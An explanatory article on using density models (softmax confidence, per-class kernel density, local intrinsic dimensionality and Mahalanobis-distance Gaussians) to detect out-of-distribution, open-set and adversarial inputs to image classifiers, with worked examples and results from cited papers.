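# Density models for detecting out-of-distribution, open-set and adversarial inputs

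## What out-of-distribution, open-set and adversarial detection are

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input does not come from the distribution that supplied a machine-learning model's training data, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Two related tasks are open-set recognition, in which a classifier must name the classes it knows and label everything else as unknown, and adversarial-example detection, which means identifying inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. All three exist because an ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. A network trained on ten kinds of object will label a picture of something else as one of those ten, often with a probability close to 1.

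One remedy is to pair the classifier with a density model, which scores how typical an input is of the training data, and to reject any input that scores too low.

### What a classifier's confidence measures

Take a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Layer by layer, it turns the pixels $x$ into new vectors of activations. The vector at a given layer holds the input's features, and the word usually refers to the last layer before the class scores. From those features the network computes one number per class, $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the ten numbers into probabilities:

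$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The largest of the ten is what people call the network's confidence.

Because the outputs have to add up to 1, $p(y \mid x)$ can only measure how the classes compare with each other. It takes for granted that one of the ten is right. The class-conditional density $p(x \mid y)$ makes no such assumption. It describes how inputs are distributed within one class, so for the class "truck" it is high at pictures that resemble the training trucks and low elsewhere. Averaging it over the classes, weighted by how common each class is, gives $p(x)$, the density of the input as such. Bayes' rule connects these quantities:

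$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

A hypothetical example shows how the division removes information about the size of $p(x)$. Suppose the ten classes are equally common and, at an ordinary photograph of a truck, the truck density is 1 in arbitrary units and the other nine densities add up to 0.001. The probability of "truck" is then 1/1.001, or about 0.999. If all ten densities are a billion times smaller at a bizarre picture, $p(x)$ is also a billion times smaller, but the softmax output is the same and the probability of "truck" is still about 0.999.

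*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for ReLU networks, the most common family. Their confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. The units of a ReLU network replace negative activations with zero. This divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the class scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outward along a straight line, which must eventually enter one region and stay there because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires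 only that no two classes have the same linear part in that region, a condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images, but it does describe what happens in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a network trained on the ten object classes reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of only 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, does not change the theorem's limit, but changing the architecture can. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence,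 because its score dominates those of the original classes far from the data. Distance from the training data is also built into a radial basis function network, much as it is into a density model, because the network's scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network falls back to equal probabilities for all classes once the input is far from every bump.

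Confidence is still useful for detection because unfamiliar inputs tend to get somewhat lower confidence than familiar ones. It can therefore rank inputs even where its face value is misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it as a detection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues date research on the problem under its present name to that paper.

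### The proposal to reject inputs of low density

Modelling $p(x)$ directly is a much older idea. Christopher Bishop proposed it in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, because companies could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were a likely source of errors. He described a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) state the rule precisely in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*: one fits a density, chooses a threshold $\lambda$, and accepts an input if $p(x) > \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. One natural choice of $\lambda$ leaves 95% of the probability mass inside the accepted region.

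At about the same time, Padhraic Smyth at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a working system that combined a classifier with a density model to monitor the pointing system of a large spacecraft-tracking antenna. The classifier, a neural network, used twelve measured features to distinguish the normal state from three known faults. In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, he pointed out that such a network has no built-in way to detect unfamiliar data, so he added a mixture of Gaussians as the density model and a fifth state, "unknown". During one test, the system assigned a stretch of data to the unknown state although nobody had introduced a fault. The raw sensor records contained large transients of unknown origin, which the network alone had labelled as one of the known faults. The density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the combined system but was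 much worse at separating the known ones, which is the basic reason for using both.

His version also makes plain what a threshold commits its user to. Suppose unknown inputs turn up with probability $\pi$ and are spread evenly, with constant density $c$, over the possible feature values. By Bayes' rule "unknown" is then the more probable explanation exactly when

$$p(x \mid \text{known}) < \frac{c\,\pi}{1-\pi}$$

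Setting a density threshold therefore means guessing how common unknown inputs are and where they fall. Smyth called the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed", and no later work has removed the need to guess. He also found that density models need much more data as the number of features grows, so he fitted his to only two of his twelve features.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes low density from ambiguity as reasons to reject an input. A blurred picture of an animal that could be a cat or a dog may have high $p(x)$, but its $p(y \mid x)$ is split between two classes, so a softmax can flag it. Inputs with low $p(x)$ are harder to detect when $p(y \mid x)$ strongly favors one class.

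The rule has its own weaknesses. Le Lan and Dinh object that density depends on how the input is represented. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about a picture, but it lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it squeezes them together, so it can reverse which of two pictures counts as typical. When large generative models made it possible to estimate $p(x)$ for raw images, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on photographs of objects gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of objects.

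### A house number, a kangaroo and an altered truck

The ten-class network receives three pictures. The first shows a house number and the second a kangaroo. The third shows a truck, but someone has changed the picture's pixel values by amounts too small to notice, which makes the network classify it as "ship".

The house number and the kangaroo are both out-of-distribution inputs, so any class the network assigns them is wrong. The kangaroo is harder to detect because it shares fur, legs and grassy backgrounds with the deer and dogs in the training set. It is called "near" out-of-distribution, and the house number is called "far". Open-set recognition has mostly dealt with near cases, and its evaluations require the system both to classify the deer as "deer" and to mark the kangaroo as "unknown". Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as the same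 problem studied under different conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for instance treating six handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown, and they discourage training on extra data. Out-of-distribution researchers usually take abnormal inputs from a second dataset, and many of them also train the model on collected outliers.

The altered picture still shows a truck. An adversarial example is $x' = x + \delta$, where the classifier's answer for $x'$ differs from its answer for $x$ and the size of $\delta$ stays below a small bound $\epsilon$. Under the most common measure of size, no single pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Attackers usually find $\delta$ by projected gradient descent. Starting from a random point near $x$, the attacker repeats three steps: compute how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, move every pixel a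 small step in the direction that increases the error, and pull the result back if it is more than $\epsilon$ from $x$. A defender can use an adversarially robust classifier, which still returns "truck", or a detector, which rejects the picture.

The first two pictures differ from the third in the type of shift. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, so the distribution of classes $P(Y)$ changes. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same and only the appearance of the inputs changes, through noise, a new camera, a drawing style or an adversarial perturbation. A semantic shift also changes the distribution of inputs $P(X)$, so a model of $p(x)$ might detect it. But a covariate shift changes $P(X)$ too, so a low density alone cannot distinguish a kangaroo from a truck in fog.

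Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject the foggy truck. The mainstream view, which Yang and colleagues share, is that a good classifier should cope with changes of appearance and a detector should flag only changes of meaning. They allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want no prediction on any scan that departs from the training data. Rejecting an image because of fog is correct under that stricter policy but a false alarm under the usual one.

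### Scores, thresholds and test sets

Nearly every detector in this field computes a score for each input, such as the softmax confidence, a density or a distance, and accepts the input if the score is on the right side of a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more abnormal inputs also tends to reject more normal ones, so researchers report figures that do not depend on one arbitrary threshold.

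Suppose a tester has 20 normal images and 10 abnormal ones, and a higher score means more normal. Six of the abnormal images score below every normal image. Two others each score above 5 normal images, and the last two each score above 10.

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of normal-abnormal pairs in which the normal image has the higher score. There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs. The six low scorers contribute 120 correct pairs and the other four contribute 15 + 15 + 10 + 10 = 50, so the AUROC is 170/200, or 85%. Guessing gives 50%.
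- For the detection rate at 95% acceptance, the tester sets the threshold so that 19 of the 20 normal images pass, then counts the abnormal images that fail. Here six of ten fail, so the rate is 60%. Papers call this figure TNR at 95% TPR, and many report its complement, FPR95, which is 40% in this case.

The AUROC and the detection rate at 95% acceptance can differ widely. Hein and colleagues tested the softmax confidence of a network trained on the ten object classes against pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 85.0%, the same as in the toy example, but the detection rate was only 21.7%. Mean confidence was 0.949 on the network's own test images and 0.800 on the house numbers, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily near the threshold.

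Neither figure reflects how rare abnormal inputs are. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are abnormal, a detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs and catches 60% of abnormal ones will catch 60 abnormal inputs and wrongly reject 4,995 normal ones.

A handful of image collections recur in almost every experiment:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in the ten classes of the running example.
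- CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size in 100 finer classes, kangaroos among them.
- SVHN has colour pictures of digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View.
- MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

CIFAR-10 against SVHN is a standard far test, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 a standard near one.

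### Two meanings of "robust", and two kinds of attacker

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines two forms of work that tre
unfamiliar and adversarial inputs together. One is unified robustness, in which a single method handles both the house number and the truck that is now classified as "ship". The method may keep the classifier's answer correct on the truck, or it may detect and refuse both pictures. One well-known detection score uses the Mahalanobis distance between an input's features and the average features of each class. A single defence is appealing because it is simpler to run and maintain than two. In some of this work, though, the "one method" is a single procedure with weights and thresholds chosen separately for each kind of input.

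In robust out-of-distribution detection, the attacker tries to fool the detector. The attacker may perturb an out-of-distribution image, such as a house number, so that the detector accepts it, or an in-distribution image, such as a truck, so that the detector rejects it. The detector's output on $x + \delta$ must match the true status of $x$ for every perturbation $\delta$ within the bound.

Robust out-of-distribution detection and unified detection can require opposite decisions on the same kind of image. A perturbed image of a truck still counts as in-distribution for a robust detector, which should pass it to the classifier, but a unified detector should reject it. A claim that a density score is "robust" therefore means little unless one knows which goal its developers had in mind.

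The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. An attacker who has every weight of the classifier may still not know that a detector exists. This attacker searches only for an input that the classifier gets wrong, and the search may push the features into a region where the density model had little training data. An attacker who knows about the detector needs an altered input that both fools the classifier and scores above the detector's threshold. If the score is differentiable, the attacker can follow its gradient just as they would follow the gradient of the classifier's error. High detection rates against attackers unaware of the detector are not evidence of how well it detects attackers who know about it.

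Experiments by Hein and colleagues show how much results on these tests can differ. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10: one in the standard way, one that also learned to give low confidence on noise images, and one that learned to do so even after a search had altered the noise to raise the network's confidence. The detection score was always the softmax confidence. The AUROCs, in percent, were as follows:

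| Abnormal input | Standard training | Plus noise | Plus altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial examples | 3.4 | 1.4 | 51.2 |

Training on noise gave a perfect score on noise but 3.2% on altered noise. A score so far below 50% means the detector almost always rated the altered images as more normal than real photographs. The same happened with adversarial examples on the standard network. The attacker did not need to know that a detector existed, because pushing the classifier firmly towards a wrong class also raises the number the detector uses. Training on altered noise fixed the result in the fourth row but raised the fifth only to chance level. The CIFAR-100 result barely changed.

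## Per-class kernel density as a test for adversarial examples

An attack can raise the softmax confidence along with the error, so a detector needs another score to identify the altered picture. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) uses the density of the predicted class. If the network labels an altered truck "ship", the picture's features may still be unlike those of the training ships, and a density model of the ships would then give it a low score. The detector became a standard baseline for later ones.

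### The off-surface assumption

A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nearly all such lists look like static. Natural pictures occupy a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all such lists. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, depending on the measure.

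Moving along the surface changes what a picture shows, so a truck gradually becomes a different truck and eventually something else. An adversarial perturbation leaves the truck as it was, so Feinman and colleagues explicitly assumed that it pushes the picture off the surface. The assumption is intuitive but unproven, since a short step along the surface could also cross a badly placed class boundary.

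If the assumption holds, an altered truck that the network labels "ship" can be in one of three places:

- It may lie far from the surface of ships, where a density model of the ships should catch it.
- It may lie near that surface and also near the boundary where the network's answer switches. The density is then not low enough to be suspicious, but the network's answer should be unstable.
- It may lie near the surface of ships but far from the boundary, for example in a pocket that the ships partly enclose. Feinman and colleagues expected serious difficulty here, because neither a low density nor an unstable answer gives the picture away.

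### Computing the density

The detector works on features from the network's last hidden layer, written $\phi(x)$, instead of on pixels. This layer has fewer dimensions, and deep layers tend to flatten the curved surfaces on which the classes lie. For each new input, the detector does the following:

1. It runs the network and records the features $\phi(x)$ and the predicted class $t$.
2. It measures the distance from $\phi(x)$ to the features of every training image in class $t$.
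3. It converts each distance into a number between 0 and 1 with a Gaussian kernel, a bump that is highest at distance zero, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

4. It rejects the input if the sum falls below a threshold.

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images in class $t$. Dividing the sum by the number of images makes large and small classes comparable. The detector has to use the predicted class because it has no access to the true one. Kernel density lets a class have any shape, whereas fitting a single Gaussian to the same features assumes that they form one oval cloud.

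The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of the bumps, and a poor choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose the features are a single number and the five training ships lie at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10. Most ships are of two common kinds, near 0 and near 10, and the one at 5 is an oddity. A new, genuine ship arrives at 0.5 and an altered truck at 5.2. Their average kernel values are:

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Genuine ship at 0.5 | Altered truck at 5.2 |
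|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000000000006 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

With $\sigma = 0.1$, each bump is so narrow that only a near-copy of a training image scores well. The genuine ship falls into the gap between 0 and 1, so it scores lower than the truck, which is close to the one odd ship. With $\sigma = 10$, the bumps merge into one broad hill that peaks near the middle of the data, where there are hardly any ships. Only the middle setting ranks the two inputs correctly.

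A common choice for the bandwidth $\sigma$ is the value that maximizes the likelihood of the training data, and a larger training set allows a smaller $\sigma$. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead picked the value that best separated adversarial from normal images, which requires examples of the attacks. Their best bandwidths were 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, so a setting that works on one dataset may not work on another.

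Feinman and colleagues also followed a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack. After each step, the density under the true class had fallen and the density under the wrong class had risen, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the network's prediction changed. They took this as support for their view that the image moves towards the wrong class's surface without reaching it. But it also means the detector's score rises as the attack moves the features further into the wrong class.

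### Dropout uncertainty as a second score

To catch altered pictures near the boundary, Feinman and colleagues also measured how unstable the network's answer is. They used dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. They left it on at test time, ran each image through the network 50 times, and computed the variance of the class probabilities across the runs. Each run uses a slightly different network, so the runs should agree only where the training data determined the answer.

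Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why the variance is more useful than the average prediction. For the blurred cat or dog, every run may return about 50% for each animal, so the average is uncertain but the variance is small. For an unfamiliar picture, some runs may return "cat" and others "dog", each with high confidence, so the variance is large. They show that the variance approximates the mutual information between the label and the network's weights, which is how much the correct label would reveal about the weights. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy, or spread, of the average prediction, so an attack that makes the network very sure of a wrong answer also forces the mutual information down.

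CIFAR-10 measurements by Feinman and colleagues show that uncertainty and density scores compensate for each other's weaknesses. When an iterative attack stopped at the first wrong answer, 83.4% of the altered images had higher uncertainty than their originals and 76.4% had lower density. When the same attack continued well past the decision boundary, only 4.0% had higher uncertainty, but 98.8% had lower density.

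They combined the two scores with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each, and trained it on adversarial examples from all the attacks they tested. Against attackers who did not know about the detector, the AUROC was 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The weakest result was 72.2%, on CIFAR-10 images altered in one large step along the gradient. The "normal" inputs included images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. This makes the test harder and more realistic, because the classifier still classifies most noisy images correctly, and a detector that reacted to any disturbance would raise many false alarms.

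### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density measures how much data lies near a point but not how that data is arranged. Ma and colleagues constructed a case in which a normal point and an adversarial one had the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The two points differed in how fast the number of neighbours grew with distance, which local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures.

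On a flat sheet covered evenly with points, doubling the radius of a circle encloses $2^2 = 4$ times as many points. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball encloses $2^3 = 8$ times as many. The exponent is the dimension, and one can estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ between a point and its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

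In a high-dimensional space, nearly all the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the furthest one. The ratios are then close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate is high.

Suppose a point on the data surface has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their mean is −0.59, so the estimate is 1/0.59, or about 1.7. If the point moves 5 units straight off the surface, the distances become 5.10, 5.39, 5.83 and 6.40 by Pythagoras' theorem. The shared height brings the ratios closer to 1, so the mean logarithm becomes −0.12 and the estimate rises to about 8.1. A move of only half a unit would raise the estimate to just 1.8, so the altered point stands out only if it moves far off the surface compared with the spacing of its neighbours.

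That may be why the signal is strongest deep in the network, where a tiny change in the pixels has had many layers to grow. In the CIFAR-10 network that Ma and colleagues used, the scores of adversarial and normal images began to separate only in the last, fully connected layers, and most clearly at the softmax output.

Ma and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a high score. An attacker can usually change every coordinate of an input, so the perturbation can use far more directions than the surface has. The altered image also lies between classes, and neighbours drawn from several class surfaces together span more dimensions than any one surface. In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) later supplied some of the missing theory by deriving lower and upper bounds on the LID of a perturbed point and showing that the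 lower bound in particular tends to rise with the size of the perturbation.

The detector of Ma and colleagues estimates LID at every layer, using 20 or 30 neighbours from a random batch of 100 normal images, and passes the results to a logistic regression. Like the combined detector of Feinman and colleagues, it needs adversarial examples for training. On CIFAR-10, with noisy images again counted as normal, the AUROCs in percent were:

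| Attack on the classifier | Kernel density | Dropout | Both | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 64.9 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Many steps, stopping at the first error | 68.4 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| Many steps, continuing past the error | 98.7 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| Changes to a few chosen pixels | 85.8 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 95.9 |
| Optimisation for a small change | 91.4 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 |

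LID came first in every row, as well as on MNIST and SVHN. It also transferred fairly well. A version trained only on one-step attacks reached between 82.3% and 93.3% on the other four attacks. The dropout detector trained the same way scored 2.65% on the attack that continues after the image is misclassified, because it had learned to flag images with high variance and that attack produces images with very low variance.

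Later tests rank the two scores less consistently. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the LID detector's success depends heavily on how the attacker makes the images, and that it often catches fewer than half of them on CIFAR-10. The ranking reversed on medical images when Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested retina photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Kernel density exceeded 99% AUROC against every attack, whereas LID fell to 64.8% for one-step attacks on the skin photographs. Ma, Niu and colleagues attribute the high detection rates to the simple features that networks learn from medical images. In their account, normal images activate only a small part of the feature map, so a small distortion stands out.

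In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the kernel density and LID scores to vision-language models, which place pictures and captions in a shared feature space, and obtained AUROCs near 100% in many settings. One exception was an attack on the layers that merge image and text in the ALBEF model, tested with ImageNet pictures, where kernel density reached 66.8% and LID 78.8%. The difference may be partly because the kernel density score uses only the image encoder's output, while the LID detector also uses the merged features.

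Other researchers have modified the dimension estimate. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) describes a variant called multiLID, which keeps the logarithm for each neighbour separate because averaging mixes information from close and distant neighbours. *GradID* (2025) estimates the dimension of a network's gradients instead of its features. Adversarial inputs should have a lower gradient dimension than clean inputs, whereas their feature dimension is expected to be higher.

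### Higher density than the original

The main objection to the method came within months, when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reported that adversarial CIFAR-10 images usually had higher kernel density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues, however, had found lower density than the originals in 92.4% of the images they made with a version of the same type of attack that changes few pixels. Whether density rises or falls therefore seems to depend on details of the attack or the network.

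Adversarial images may still lie off the surface of natural images, but this undermines the inference that they therefore have low density in the last layer. The surface is a set of images, while the detector measures density among features, and many different images can have nearly the same features. The network also computes its class scores directly from the last hidden layer, so an attack that makes "ship" the most probable class has to move the features towards values that the network associates with ships. Training images of ships are often common around those values. The features of the MNIST digits moved in the same way, and the density of the wrong class rose at every stage of the attack.

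*PixelDefend* (2017) measured density in pixel space rather than feature space. It fitted a generative model to CIFAR-10 images and found that the likelihoods of adversarial images differed significantly from those of normal ones. An altered image of a truck can therefore be improbable in pixel space even when its features are typical of a ship.

The evidence for this assumption is mixed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the surface learned by a generative model. It also constructed adversarial examples that stay on the surface, for instance by removing the tail of a handwritten character, although these were much harder to find. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reported that approximately on-surface examples fooled networks more often than off-surface ones.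 Both results depend on an approximation of the surface, because nobody has an exact description of the set of natural photographs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) avoids this problem by using artificial data from a known process, so the correct label and the position relative to the surface can be computed.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues offer the most recent argument in favour. They found that attacks on one vision-language model shift features in directions along which normal images hardly vary, and they proved that altered images lie further from normal ones on average. But the proof assumes that the attacker moves the features as far as possible relative to the spread of normal images, which an attacker who only needs a wrong answer has no reason to do.

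Even if every adversarial example were off the surface, being off the surface would not be enough to identify one. Salvatore and colleagues sampled the pictures that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence, and found that they vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, natural photographs of a class vary in about 10. Almost any change to a photograph, including random noise, therefore moves it off the surface. Yet the CIFAR-10 network that Feinman and colleagues tested still classified 79.2% of noisy images correctly, compared with 82.6% of clean ones.

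## One Gaussian per class as a single score for both kinds of input

Kernel density treats all directions in feature space alike. A Gaussian is a cruder model of a class, with only a mean and a covariance matrix, but it accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector from such Gaussians that works on any trained softmax network. They tested it on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, and at the time they knew of no other detector that did well on both.

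### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Suppose that the features $\phi$ of class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$, and that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix records how much the features vary in each direction, and sharing it is what "tied covariance" means. The density of class $k$ is then

$$p(\phi \mid y=k) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}D_k\right), \qquad D_k = (\phi-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi-\mu_k)$$

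where $Z$ is a constant that makes the density add up to 1. $D_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. When the features vary independently of each other, it is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by the variance of that feature. Multiplying it out gives three terms:

$$D_k = \phi^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi \;-\; 2\,\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi \;+\; \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

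The quadratic term $\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi$ depends on the input but not on the class. When Bayes' rule divides the density of one class by the sum over all classes, the factor $\exp(-\frac{1}{2}\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi)$ appears in every term above and below the line, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax:

$$p(y=k \mid \phi) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top \phi + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top \phi + b_j)}, \qquad w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log \pi_k$$

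Here $\pi_k$ is the share of inputs that belong to class $k$. The formula has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary network. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would not cancel, and the boundaries between classes would be curved.

The factor that cancels in the softmax but remains in the density is the one needed for detection, because it shrinks as the features move away from all the classes.

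For example, suppose two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0), and in both classes the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.04. The class scores then differ by $4\phi_1 - 8$, where $\phi_1$ is the first feature, so the second feature doesn't affect the classification.

| Features | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (4, 0) | Probability of the class at (4, 0) |
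|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.88 |
| (2.5, 0.6) | 15.25 | 11.25 | 0.88 |
| (10, 0) | 100 | 36 | almost exactly 1 |

In two dimensions, 95% of a Gaussian class lies within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5.99 from its mean. A detector with that threshold accepts (2.5, 0) and rejects the other two points. The softmax cannot separate (2.5, 0) from (2.5, 0.6), and it is most confident about (10, 0), which is the furthest from both classes. Euclidean distance hardly separates the two points at 2.5, which lie 1.50 and 1.62 from the nearer mean. To separate them clearly, a distance must account for the narrow spread of the second feature, which puts 0.6 three standard deviations from the mean.

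### A softmax does not imply Gaussian features

A softmax can be derived from Gaussian classes, but the converse fails, which is a standard result found in course notes such as *cs229 notes2*. Lee and colleagues started from a softmax, so their suggestion that the features "might also follow" Gaussian distributions is a guess.

Let the density of each class be proportional to $h(\phi)\exp(w_k^\top\phi)$, where $h$ is any positive function for which the densities can be normalized. Bayes' rule still gives a softmax with weights $w_k$, because $h$ cancels just as the quadratic factor does in the Gaussian case. If $h$ is Gaussian, the result is the model with tied covariance, but $h$ could also have several peaks or a hole in the middle. Training the softmax does not directly constrain $h$, which is the part of the density that the detector relies on.

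As evidence for the Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues used it as a classifier, assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean. With ResNet, a common image network, it classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 93.6% for the network's own softmax. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 77.9% and 78.1%. The gap on CIFAR-100 was larger with DenseNet, another common image network (74.0% against 77.6%). With an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the Gaussian model was over five percentage points less accurate than softmax.

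However, high accuracy is weak support for the Gaussian assumption, because it depends only on which mean is nearest and not on how fast the density falls away from it. An example in Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* has two classes, each a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian. A classifier that assumes one Gaussian per class has a 23.2% error rate, and logistic regression, the two-class version of a softmax, has a 22.1% error rate. The Gaussian classifier is about as accurate as logistic regression even though neither class is Gaussian.

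Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) also found direct evidence against tied covariance. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, they trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two output values for each image. The zeros and ones formed clusters of clearly different shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) give a geometric reason in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* A softmax layer scores each class by the inner product of the features and that class's weights, which depends largely on the angle between them. Each class's features therefore tend to stretch outward from the origin in their own direction, and clusters stretched in different directions cannot share one covariance matrix.

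The paper's anonymous reviewers also noticed the gap (NIPS, 2018). One asked why every class should have the same covariance and doubted that features are Gaussian except very deep in the network. The second doubt matters because the full detector also uses shallow layers.

### Computing the score

To fit the model, Lee and colleagues ran the training images through the finished network once. At the end of each of the network's main blocks they averaged every feature map over the picture, which leaves one number per map. For each class they computed the mean $\mu_k$ of these features. For the tied covariance they took each image's deviation from its own class mean and pooled the deviations of all classes:

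$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_k)(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_k)^\top$$

The network itself does not change. For a new input $x$, the detector does the following at each of the chosen layers:

1. It finds the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance.
2. It changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces this distance, which gives a slightly altered picture $\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x D_k)$.
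3. It runs $\hat{x}$ through the network and records $M = -\min_k D_k$, the negative of the smallest squared distance.

It then takes a weighted sum of the layers' values and rejects the input if the sum is too low. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, $M$ is the logarithm of the density under the nearest class. Unlike kernel density, the procedure does not depend on the class the network predicts, and the nearest class can differ between layers.

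The pixel change in step 2 works like a one-step adversarial attack in reverse, since it makes the picture look more normal to the detector. The idea came from ODIN, an earlier detector that adjusts the input to raise its score and also divides the class scores by a large constant before the softmax. ODIN's designers had observed that the adjustment raises the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones.

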